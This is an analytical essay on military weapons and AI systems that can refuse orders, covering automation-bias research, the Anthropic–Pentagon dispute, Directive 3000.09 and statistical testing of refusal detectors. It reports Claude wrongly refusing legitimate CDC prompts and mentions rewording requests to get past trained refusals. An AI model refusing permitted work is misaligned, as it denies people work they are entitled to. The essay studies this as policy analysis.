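In 1995 the psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had volunteers work on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten volunteers responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of genuine alarms, so people in the 25% group ignored most alarms. If officers behaved this way with the 27% detector and could not tell right refusals from wrong ones, they would override about 13 of the 18 right ones.

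False alarms also do more harm than missed events. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley asked 32 students to track a target while an automated aid helped them monitor a second system. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms affected how the students behaved both when there was an alarm and when there wasn't, while misses mainly affected how they behaved when there wasn't.

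People with real responsibilities may handle false alerts better. Two years later Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision alerts in American air traffic control, of which 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that got no response, but the study found no evidence that controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding to them late. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, because they were already watching both aircraft. An officer whose only view of the roof comes from a missile's camera has no such independent check.

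Hospitals have a closer equivalent of the tick-box override. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety alerts. These figures show how routine an override can become, but not that the doctors were usually wrong, because many of the alerts were irrelevant.

The opposite problem is that people believe machines too readily. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students through a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events. When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges. Staff using a missile that can refuse orders could make the same mistake by treating the absence of a refusal as proof that a target is lawful. They might then check targets less carefully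 than they did before.

In a later study, published in 2024, Colin Holbrook, Alan Wagner (who had also worked on the responsibility advisor) and two colleagues used a task that more closely resembled a decision to strike. They briefly showed people pictures of supposed enemies and civilians. Participants identified each target, heard a robot's assessment and then decided whether to fire. The robot disagreed with them at random, yet in most of those cases they changed their answer to match it, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

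By contrast, the software's labels did not significantly influence the Australian trainee officers described earlier. This may be because Holbrook's participants saw the pictures only briefly and knew that they were unsure, while the trainees watched a film and felt confident even when they were wrong. If so, a warning will influence officers who have doubts but have little effect on the confident officers who need it most. That is a reason to require a second person or fresh evidence instead of a more prominent warning.

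Officers also have to consider who will blame them. In 2019 Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz published three survey studies about a hypothetical strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. Lawyers and commanders had approved the strike, and a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone either launched it or cancelled it. For each kind of agent, more than 80% of the respondents included in the analysis said it should launch. The human pilot got more blame for cancelling than for launching, a gap that was smaller or absent for the machines.

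Malle's team attributed this to the chain of command. Respondents seemed to excuse a pilot who did what his superiors had approved, but did not readily think of a machine as having superiors. The results have a large gap, because 28% of respondents were not comfortable morally judging the AI and 49% were not comfortable morally judging the drone.

Takanori Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found a different pattern in 2021, when they gave Japanese and American participants dilemmas in which a robot or a human could sacrifice one person to save several. In both countries, participants blamed the robot more than the human for failing to act. The dilemmas didn't involve a military order, which may be why participants blamed the robot more. Neither study included the officer who matters most here, one who could override a machine's refusal but lets it stand. If observers judge that officer as they judged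 Malle's pilot, they will blame him for the lost target, which gives him a personal reason to override.

### Contract terms, remote shut-offs and trained refusals

An override deals with one refusal at a time. Somebody may also want to change the rule behind the refusals after the weapon is in service, and the company that supplied the software may have its own view about that change. A supplier can limit what a customer does in three quite different ways.

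| Limit | How it takes effect | What the military can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer promises not to use the software for a purpose, but the software still works | Use it anyway and face a legal dispute, renegotiate, or change supplier |
| Remote shut-off | The supplier disables or changes a system already in use | Keep the system off the supplier's network and control every update |
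| Trained refusal | The model declines some requests because of how the supplier trained it | Test before accepting it, ask for retraining, or use another model |

Only the remote shut-off lets a supplier intervene during an operation. A trained refusal can also stop work during one, but nobody at the company is making that decision at the time. An officer generally has no two-person code to override the refusal, though he can reword the request and hope the system accepts it.

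### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, involved all three. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

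Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

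The department objected to a company having any say over lawful missions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later described a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Such a call would in effect refer the decision to a higher authority, but that authority would be a private company outside the chain of command, and waiting for its answer could delay a mission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

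On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Formal notice followed in early March. Michael warned in a supporting memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Lin's order records unrebutted evidence that the company cannot read the department's prompts, or access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its usage policy, which was "a purely contractual limit". By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim about secret access.

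Concerns about trained behaviour are harder to dismiss. Anthropic uses training, among other methods, to steer Claude away from conduct it considers harmful. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its partners to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC suspected malice. Still, Anthropic's training choices had caused Claude to wrongly refuse requests from a customer doing legitimate work.

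Two courts have reached different results on two designations, each made under a different statute. On 27 August Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet that statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (Thayer, 2026) that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

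On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" and reports his view that the department reasonably feared the company might manipulate the model's design. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute concerns a supplier's conduct, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

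The findings about the technology are easier to reconcile than the rulings. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the department already has, but it trains the next one, which the department will eventually want. As an obvious safeguard, the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would be insufficient. The tests might well miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations, but this is true of every supplier's model.

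Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the full court would probably take the case. In a CNBC interview the same day, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael still called the company a risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits Anthropic says it insisted on.

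OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would let the company build its own safety layer and would not force it to make a model do a task that the model refused. Amodei, a competitor, called the safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees. If Altman's account is accurate, the Pentagon tolerated trained refusals from OpenAI while treating Anthropic's restrictions as a security threat. The actual terms may be less generous than Altman told staff.

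Of the three limits, a contract term troubles a commander least because it cannot make the software fail during an attack. The department has a stronger case against a trained refusal that the supplier has not disclosed, since nobody can plan for it. Henderson's distinction would protect a supplier that discloses its restrictions, but the majority's reading leaves even that supplier exposed if it builds in a refusal the customer does not want.

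### What the June memorandum allows

The White House issued NSPM-11, which bars supplier control, after the dispute began and before either ruling. It requires agencies to ensure that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because the approval requirement could apply to all of these acts or only to modification. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the rule as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying systems "without prior approval", which matches the first interpretation.

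The ban clearly covers a remote shut-off. It is less clear whether it covers a trained refusal, since a company that has handed over a fixed model can no longer control it. A contract term might count as a way to "prevent use", although the company could enforce it only through a court. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year where they need a supplier, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

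The memorandum also calls for "controllable" systems, which people can monitor and take corrective action on. A missile with no link and no override fits that definition poorly, whether or not it can refuse. But the memorandum defines the chain of command as a means to accomplish "a lawful objective", so it does not support an officer who overrides a refusal in order to commit a crime. It also orders a revision of Directive 3000.09.

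Someone in the government must still control changes to the weapon and its list of protected places. The list needs daily updates as clinics open and move, but the rule against attacking those places should rarely change. A sensible arrangement would let one officer add a hospital to the list but require two to remove one, for the same reason that one person can stop Arkin's weapon and two must release it. Changes to the rule or the detector would carry the ministry's digital signature, and the weapon would reject any change without it, including one from the supplier.

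Requiring the government to test and approve a corrected detector before any missile can run it would slow down repairs. If the enemy starts using a new pattern that turns missiles away, the supplier may have a fix within days, but until the government approves it, local units would have to rely on overrides or on weapons that cannot refuse.

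## Whether refusal fits the requirement for human judgment over force

Before the Pentagon approves a refusal rule, it has to decide whether its policy allows one. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who studies a target and orders a strike has exercised that judgment, and a missile that then turns away prevents the decision from being carried out. Yet since 2012 the same directive has also required weapons to break off certain attacks on their own.

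### What the directive already requires

The first version of that requirement concerned only time. A weapon had to complete an engagement within a timeframe consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else end it or seek further input from a person. The 2023 revision, which the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* reproduces, added the geographic area and other relevant constraints. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz, whose office wrote the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

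Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy an air-defence launcher inside a marked area before noon, when friendly aircraft are due to arrive. The drone finds the launcher at 11:58 but cannot reach it until 12:03. It must break off or ask the operator for more time, and if the enemy has jammed the radio, it can only break off.

This refusal carries out the commander's intent, because the commander set the deadline. The directive has no provision for a weapon that detects the target the commander wants hit but refuses to attack it.

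The missile that finds an unexpected red cross falls between these two cases. The commander set no limit concerning red crosses, but he did not intend to hit a hospital. Under the directive, designers must minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which its glossary defines as damage to people or objects that nobody meant to target. A missile that spares the hospital therefore serves the directive's purpose, although the directive does not require designers to fit a red-cross detector.

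The glossary also counts collateral damage as unintended if it goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Read strictly, this means all three must allow the damage, so unlawful harm to bystanders would be "unintended" even if the commander had accepted it. A lawyer could use that wording to defend a refusal on grounds of proportionality. The argument fails if the commander makes the hospital the target, because he then intends to hit it.

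| Reason for the refusal | How the directive treats it |
|---|---|
| The attack would fall outside the commander's time or area | Requires the weapon to stop or ask |
| The target has a protected sign that the commander did not know about | Does not require a refusal, but its aim of avoiding unintended engagements supports one |
| The commander knows the target is a working hospital and orders the strike | Makes the order unlawful for the people involved, but gives the weapon no role |
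| The software attributes a lawful order to revenge | Has no provision that would support a refusal |

False refusals count against a designer under the same text. The 2012 glossary lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of a weapon's failure. By this definition, a missile that turns away from a headquarters because of a cross painted on the building has failed, even if its software worked perfectly.

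The word "appropriate" is flexible. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the United States explained that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. It added that judgment concerns broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. On that view, a commander who launches a fire-and-forget missile has exercised enough judgment even though nobody can steer it afterwards. By the same reasoning, people can exercise judgment before launch by choosing a refusal rule, as they do by choosing a target.

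The directive also requires a special review by senior officials for many autonomous weapons, but generally not for semi-autonomous missiles, which it defines as those that engage only targets an operator has selected. Adding a red-cross detector to such a missile would not change its classification unless the missile then searched for another target.

### The overdue revision

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to update the directive. In late July, Tan was still arguing over what the update should contain. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published one. It may have revised the directive privately, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Until a new text is public, designers outside the department can work only from the 2023 version.

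In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that a Pentagon AI memo from January had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. Hegseth could have suspended the requirement by memo, but later documents suggest that he did not. The White House later ordered an update to the directive that contains the requirement, and it would hardly have done so without mentioning that the directive's central rule was already gone. A week after that order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, describing the directive as the Pentagon's core policy since January 2023 and asking what would protect people if a revision curtailed human judgment. A Bloomberg report from late June, published in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, also described the directive's design reviews as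 current policy.

Human Rights Watch was right, however, to worry about the direction of policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that the January memo promised "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" and describes a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Those principles come from a 2021 memo and have less force than a directive. The division that teaches them had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The requirement for human judgment can stay in force while few people have the time to apply it.

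The need for a settled text is growing. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which concerns building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange". A command with that mission will order large numbers of weapons, and deciding on refusal rules would be much cheaper before the production lines start.

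NSPM-11 also requires an annual review of the directive, whereas the 2012 version lasted a decade. Annual reviews suit policy on fast-moving software, but a missile can take years to develop and stay in storage for decades. A refusal rule that complies with one edition of the directive may therefore conflict with the next, unless the department can update stored missiles.

Congress could make the principle harder to change by putting it in a statute, which a secretary could not undo by revising a directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. Whether a weapon could refuse an order would depend heavily on the wording. A missile that declines to attack would comply with a rule that people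 must have authority over each lethal act. But if the rule required people to have the final word on whether an attack proceeds, a missile with no radio link could hardly ever refuse.

### Respect for the chain of command

The White House wants the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain as the succession of people through whom authority is exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective". An officer could read this as requiring AI systems to obey orders, but a supporter of refusal could reply that an order to shell a hospital falls outside the definition because its objective is unlawful.

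The supporter's reading works for an order whose entire purpose is criminal. It helps less with most unlawful attacks, because commanders often pursue a lawful objective by an unlawful method. Capturing a town is a lawful objective even if the commander plans to do it by shelling the town's clinics. A designer cannot tell from the definition which attacks in pursuit of that objective a weapon should refuse.

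The word "individuals" in the definition also matters. A weapon has no place in the succession of command, so it has no authority of its own to overrule a captain. But it can apply a red-cross rule that the defence secretary has approved, because the secretary outranks the captain. The system that Grimal and Pollard propose would be harder to reconcile with the definition, since it could reject a lawful order because of a motive that nobody in the chain of command had forbidden.

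A government that approves all the rules can approve bad ones. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the dispute with Anthropic did not settle who decides what is lawful, and names AI laboratories, the executive, the courts and Congress as candidates. Under the memorandum, the executive would decide for its own weapons, at least until a court or Congress intervened. If the executive misreads the law, the rules in its missiles will contain the same error.

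If the Pentagon builds the AI-initiated systems anticipated in its new targeting doctrine, a refusal rule would block a proposal from other software, much as Arkin's governor does. It would not overrule a commander's order or any other human decision, and the people who wrote the rule might be the only ones who had considered that kind of target in advance. According to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

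### Holland Michel's objection

Arthur Holland Michel argues that a weapon that refuses orders on legal grounds can damage what the human judgment standard protects. He distinguishes between preventing people from breaking the law and enabling them to follow it. To comply with a law, he says, a person must be able to follow it deliberately instead of breaking it. A weapon that makes breaking the law impossible takes away that ability, so its user has neither complied with the law nor broken it, but done "some third thing".

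He thinks the problem gets worse as refusal systems improve. A self-destruct timer has little to do with the user's legal choices, while software that checks each order against the law of war takes over most of them. As the user's capacity to comply with that law shrinks, it becomes harder to meet the standards that most people in the debate set for using autonomous weapons lawfully. He accepts that the results may look the same from outside, because the hospital is still standing in either case.

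The argument applies to fewer officers than it seems to, because an officer who would never order a strike on a hospital never triggers the refusal rule. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar case, in which a man decides to do something for his own reasons, unaware that somebody would have forced him to do it if he had wavered. Frankfurt argued that the man is still responsible for the act, because the person waiting to intervene played no part in it. Likewise, an officer who spares a hospital because the law protects it has complied with the law, even if the missile would have refused to hit it anyway. Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion, but they would have to explain why soldiers who would never steal weapons cannot be honest when the armoury is locked.

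An officer who does not know about the hospital, by contrast, wants to comply but has the wrong facts. The missile corrects his mistake and produces the result he wanted, as a late warning from a scout would have.

Holland Michel's description fits best when the officer knows about the hospital and orders the strike anyway. That officer has certainly not complied, but the law already treats what he did as an attempt. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers people who take a substantial step towards a war crime that fails for reasons outside their control, and American military law also punishes attempts. The weapon's refusal saves the patients but doesn't change the officer's choice or his guilt for it.

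The remaining worry is that if weapons catch the obvious mistakes for years, officers may stop looking for them and may lose the skill of judging harder cases that no software covers. Ingvild Bode (2026), from the same Danish research centre that published Holland Michel's essay, also told a UN meeting in June that discussions of human judgment have neglected human agency. A military can respond by training officers to justify each target before they see the software's assessment. This takes some time, but that is a much smaller loss than giving up the detector.

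Nathan Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will instead of replacing it. This distinction can separate acceptable refusals from troubling ones. A commander who picks a missile because it turns away from hospitals has extended his will, while one who receives the same missile without being told about the rule has not and can fairly complain if it turns away.

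### When holding fire costs lives

A simpler reply to Holland Michel is that the directive sets a standard for using force, and when a weapon refuses to fire, there is no use of force to judge. The clause on breaking off attacks supports this reading, because it lets a weapon stop without human approval.

This reply is right about a cruise missile on its way to a fixed headquarters, but wrong when people are relying on the weapon for protection. Suppose a drone is about to destroy a rocket launcher that has a 50% chance of killing 20 people in a refugee column. The software detects a cross on a building within the blast area and refuses to strike. At the earlier detector's middle setting, there is a 27% chance that the cross is genuine, in which case the strike would kill 15 patients.

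On these invented figures, attacking would kill about four people on average, and refusing would let about ten die. The strike's legality would still depend on proportionality and on whether the drone had a better way to attack. But no person decided that the ten should die to spare the four. The drone's software could not have made that decision either, because its camera was pointing at the building, not the refugees.

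American policy also treats some uses of force as a duty. Under the US standing rules of engagement, unit commanders have a right and an "obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or a demonstrated intention to commit one. If a ship's gun will not fire when the captain orders it to in self-defense, it stops him from carrying out that obligation and arguably overrides his judgment over the use of force.

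The standard should therefore cover withholding force wherever lives depend on it. For a cruise missile, officials can exercise their judgment when they approve the refusal rule. For a defensive gun, someone on the ship needs to be able to make it fire, and providing that override is part of meeting the directive. For the drone and the refugees, the specification should at least require the software to report the problem while the drone still has time to circle, since the operator may know about the column.

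### Whether only people can make legal judgments

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that only humans can apply the law of war. According to Anews, before the November conference the UN human rights office questioned whether machines could make the complex assessments the law requires. If they cannot, it seems inconsistent to let a machine decide that a commander's order is illegal.

According to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the law places its obligations on people and does not require weapons to make legal determinations, though a weapon may make factual ones. Whether a roof has a red cross on it is a question of fact. People already answered the legal question when they wrote the rule "abort on an unexpected red cross", as a commander does when he tells sentries not to shoot at ambulances. A MinAI weapon can therefore refuse without making a legal judgment.

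The distinction gives much less support to the ethical governor, which compares estimated civilian harm with a rating for the target's importance. A person supplies the rating, but the software applies it to a situation that person may never have imagined. Someone who believes that machines cannot judge whether an attack is excessive should doubt a machine's decision to refuse as well as its decision to fire. Such a critic may still prefer a mistaken refusal to a mistaken attack, but that preference does not make the machine's judgment more reliable.

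Kevin Jon Heller (2023) rejects the premise that people judge well when to use force. He argues that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons assumes a human soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally, and he cites psychological research on how fear and bias distort decisions in combat. The Kabul drone strike supports his point, since the crew watched an aid worker for eight hours and still killed him. But the case shows only that people are unreliable, and a machine could be unreliable in different and less familiar ways.

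However skilled a weapon's software is, a person still has to answer for the refusals it gets wrong. Toni Erskine, in *AI and the future of IR*, considers it uncontroversial that present AI systems, including an armed sentry robot tested in the zone between North and South Korea, are not moral agents or bearers of duties.

### Judging in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), S. Kate Devitt, lead author of the earlier paper on trusted human-AI networks, proposed an "advance control directive" so that a person can answer for decisions a weapon makes when nobody is watching. A commander would use it to authorise a system's future actions before it goes into operation. Devitt had in mind engagements too fast for people to follow and operations too slow for anyone to stay attentive. The idea comes from advance care directives in medicine, which tell doctors what treatment a person would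 accept or refuse if they could no longer speak.

Suppose a navy leaves an underwater drone to guard a harbour for six weeks. Before it sails, the commander and a lawyer write rules that allow it to attack submarines inside a marked zone, require it to hold fire if it picks up a hospital ship's acoustic signal, and end its authority to attack on a fixed date. In the fifth week, the drone detects a submarine and a hospital ship close together and does not fire. The commander may be asleep at the time, but he made that decision before the drone sailed, when he had time to think and could consult a lawyer.

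Such a document answers much of Holland Michel's objection, since the commander who signs it has deliberately chosen to follow the law. If the drone lets a submarine sink a ferry, investigators can also use the document to ask whether the instruction was reasonable when the commander wrote it.

In 2004 Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that living wills, a common form of advance directive, had largely failed. This was partly because healthy people are bad at predicting what they will want in an illness they have never had, and partly because the documents often did not reach the doctors who needed them. A commander writing rules in a quiet office has much the same difficulty with prediction. He may write a rule about hospital ships without thinking of one sailing directly above an enemy submarine for cover.

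Patients also decide mainly about their own bodies, and can change their minds while they are able to. The harbour commander decides for the crews of other ships, and cannot change his instructions once the drone is out of contact. A short expiry date limits both problems, as does an instruction on what the drone should do in situations the document does not mention. A weapon on the attack should usually hold fire in those situations. The choice is harder for a defensive weapon, because the ship may be sunk if the weapon holds fire.

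### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have reached partial agreement on similar ideas. In 2019 the group of government experts on autonomous weapons adopted a principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. In its 2023 report, the group recommended that states, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A weapon that stops at those limits behaves much like one that follows the breaking-off clause in the American directive. Neither text calls for a weapon to overrule the person who set the limits.

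The November 2026 review conference did not settle whether any of this will become binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could have blocked the proposal. Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

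The experts must also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that a treaty was "still open", Anews reported. In a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed negotiations. That support gives some basis for her optimism, but a majority matters little in a forum where each of the main opponents can veto the result.

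A future instrument might not cover most weapons that can refuse to attack. The draft definition leaves out a MinAI missile because a person selects its target. It would cover a drone that hunts for tanks by itself, and a refusal rule could help the drone's owner comply. If the rules allow the drone to attack only objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC wants, it needs software that rejects everything else.

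In its 2021 position, the ICRC proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This concern does not seem to apply to a drone just because its user cannot foresee every refusal. The ability to refuse makes it harder to predict whether the drone will strike, but it also gives the user more certainty that it will not strike a clinic. The concern does apply to a missile with no planned place to come down after it refuses, because the refusal itself then has an unpredictable effect.

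## Testing a weapon that can refuse

The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) tells testers to assess how well users can predict what an AI-enabled system will do, including outside its expected limits. To measure this for refusals, testers can show trained officers pictures of 50 targets, ask which ones a missile would refuse to strike, and compare their answers with its software's decisions on the same pictures. If the officers guess wrong on a third of the pictures, the missile is hard to predict, even if all its decisions were right.

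The tester must also show that the missile refuses when it should, attacks when it should, and keeps doing both when an enemy tries to make it fail. The supplier must use the same software and threshold in every test, because a missile that never attacked would pass the refusal test, and one with no detector would never wrongly refuse.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks of testers

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing of every weapon it covers, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it. It also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so a supplier cannot meet the standard with a missile that refuses to engage in every uncertain case.

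The directive requires further testing of any change made to the weapon after the first operational tests, to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded", but it does not list those features. A specification should name the refusal function as one of them. Otherwise, an update meant to improve the missile's guidance could weaken its red-cross detector without anyone noticing.

Scharre (2023) pointed out that the older text required these measures to "ensure" that weapons would work properly, while the 2023 text requires only "sufficient confidence", which he called softer. The new wording is at least more realistic, since no number of tests can guarantee how a neural network will behave, but someone still has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

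### How many trials are enough

Suppose a missile wrongly refuses a fraction p of lawful attacks. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a false refusal is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is roughly 3/n. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the detection rate. A detector that catches exactly 90% of red crosses would catch all 29 in a test only 4.7% of the time, so a perfect score on 29 supports a rate above 90%.

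| Test result | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No false refusals in 300 trials | False refusals below 1% |
| No false refusals in 3,000 trials | False refusals below 0.1% |
| One false refusal in 473 trials | False refusals below 1% |
| 29 detections in 29 trials | Detection above 90% |
| 45 detections in 46 trials | Detection above 90% |
| 299 detections in 299 trials | Detection above 99% |

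A test that allows no errors will often fail good missiles. A missile with a true false-refusal rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 300 trials without an error only 22% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, it would pass about 74% of the time. A buyer can make the test fairer by running more trials and allowing an error or two, as long as the contract sets both numbers in advance.

Suppliers will also want to retake the test after failing. A missile with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the software has not changed between attempts, the tester should count all the trials together.

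### Why a good result expires

These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the trials. If a missile had no false refusals in 300 trials, but only ten of the trials took place in smoke, its false-refusal rate in smoke could be as high as 26%. The bounds also require the trials to be independent. If 300 pictures show only ten roofs, they may count for little more than ten trials, because a detector that misreads a roof once will probably misread it again.

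Testing every combination of conditions separately is expensive. Three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three dive angles make 108 combinations, and 300 trials of each would come to 32,400. The Department of Defense manual suggests combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between conditions. Testers could include every pair of conditions, such as night with haze, in 12 combinations. This would help them find faults, but it would not support a 1% limit for each of the 108 combinations.

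A software change also ends the guarantee, because the updated detector may make different mistakes. According to the manual, repeated training on the same data can produce different models, and compressing a model to fit another computer may affect its performance. Even if the supplier changes only the compression, the testers need to repeat the trials.

That conflicts with another requirement in the directive, that engineers be able to reprogram the weapon quickly. Testers can ease the conflict by keeping a large library of recorded approaches and running each new version through it overnight. They would then repeat only the flights that the change might affect.

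### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Galliott and Scholz cite a 1987 commentary that extends this duty to existing weapons if a modification alters their function. They conclude that adding MinAI to an already approved weapon requires a new review. Article 36 does not bind the United States, but the directive requires legal reviews when the Pentagon modifies autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

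A change that can only stop attacks still needs legal review, because a missile that turns away comes down somewhere else, and the lawyers need to know where. They also need the test results, since planners may come to rely on the missile.

Galliott and Scholz note that reviewers have usually examined a weapon's technical performance and assumed that people would decide how to use it. A refusal function puts one of those decisions inside the weapon, so lawyers and engineers have to review it together. Article 36 does not prescribe a review method, so two states could examine the same missile and reach different conclusions. Galliott and Scholz would like states to share data and algorithms through these reviews, but the article does not require them to.

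A full legal review of every software update would be impractical. A sensible rule would reopen the review when an update changes what the missile refuses, how certain it must be or where it goes after refusing. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the directive similarly requires a new approval if the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved.

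### An order of work

Testers should run the cheapest tests first, because they can fix a badly written rule on paper in an afternoon, whereas discovering it on a range may use up several missiles.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often subjective, incomplete or untestable. For example, "respect protected sites" is untestable and would need to be replaced with a rule that can be tested, such as "abort on detecting an unexpected red cross at least two metres wide inside the blast area". If two lawyers review the same 20 scenes and disagree about what the missile should do, they need to rewrite the rule before anyone works on the code. Testers should be involved at this stage, and GAO has recommended that Pentagon policy include them in planning how to buy a weapon.

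The manual requires testers to keep an independent set of recorded pictures that the developers never see, including some unlike the training data. For this missile, the set should include pictures of local clinics, faded crosses and red tarpaulins. A detector that does well on the developers' pictures but badly on the withheld ones needs more varied training. If the developers have seen the pictures it failed on, the testers need a new withheld set. If only one kind of error is too frequent, moving the threshold may be enough.

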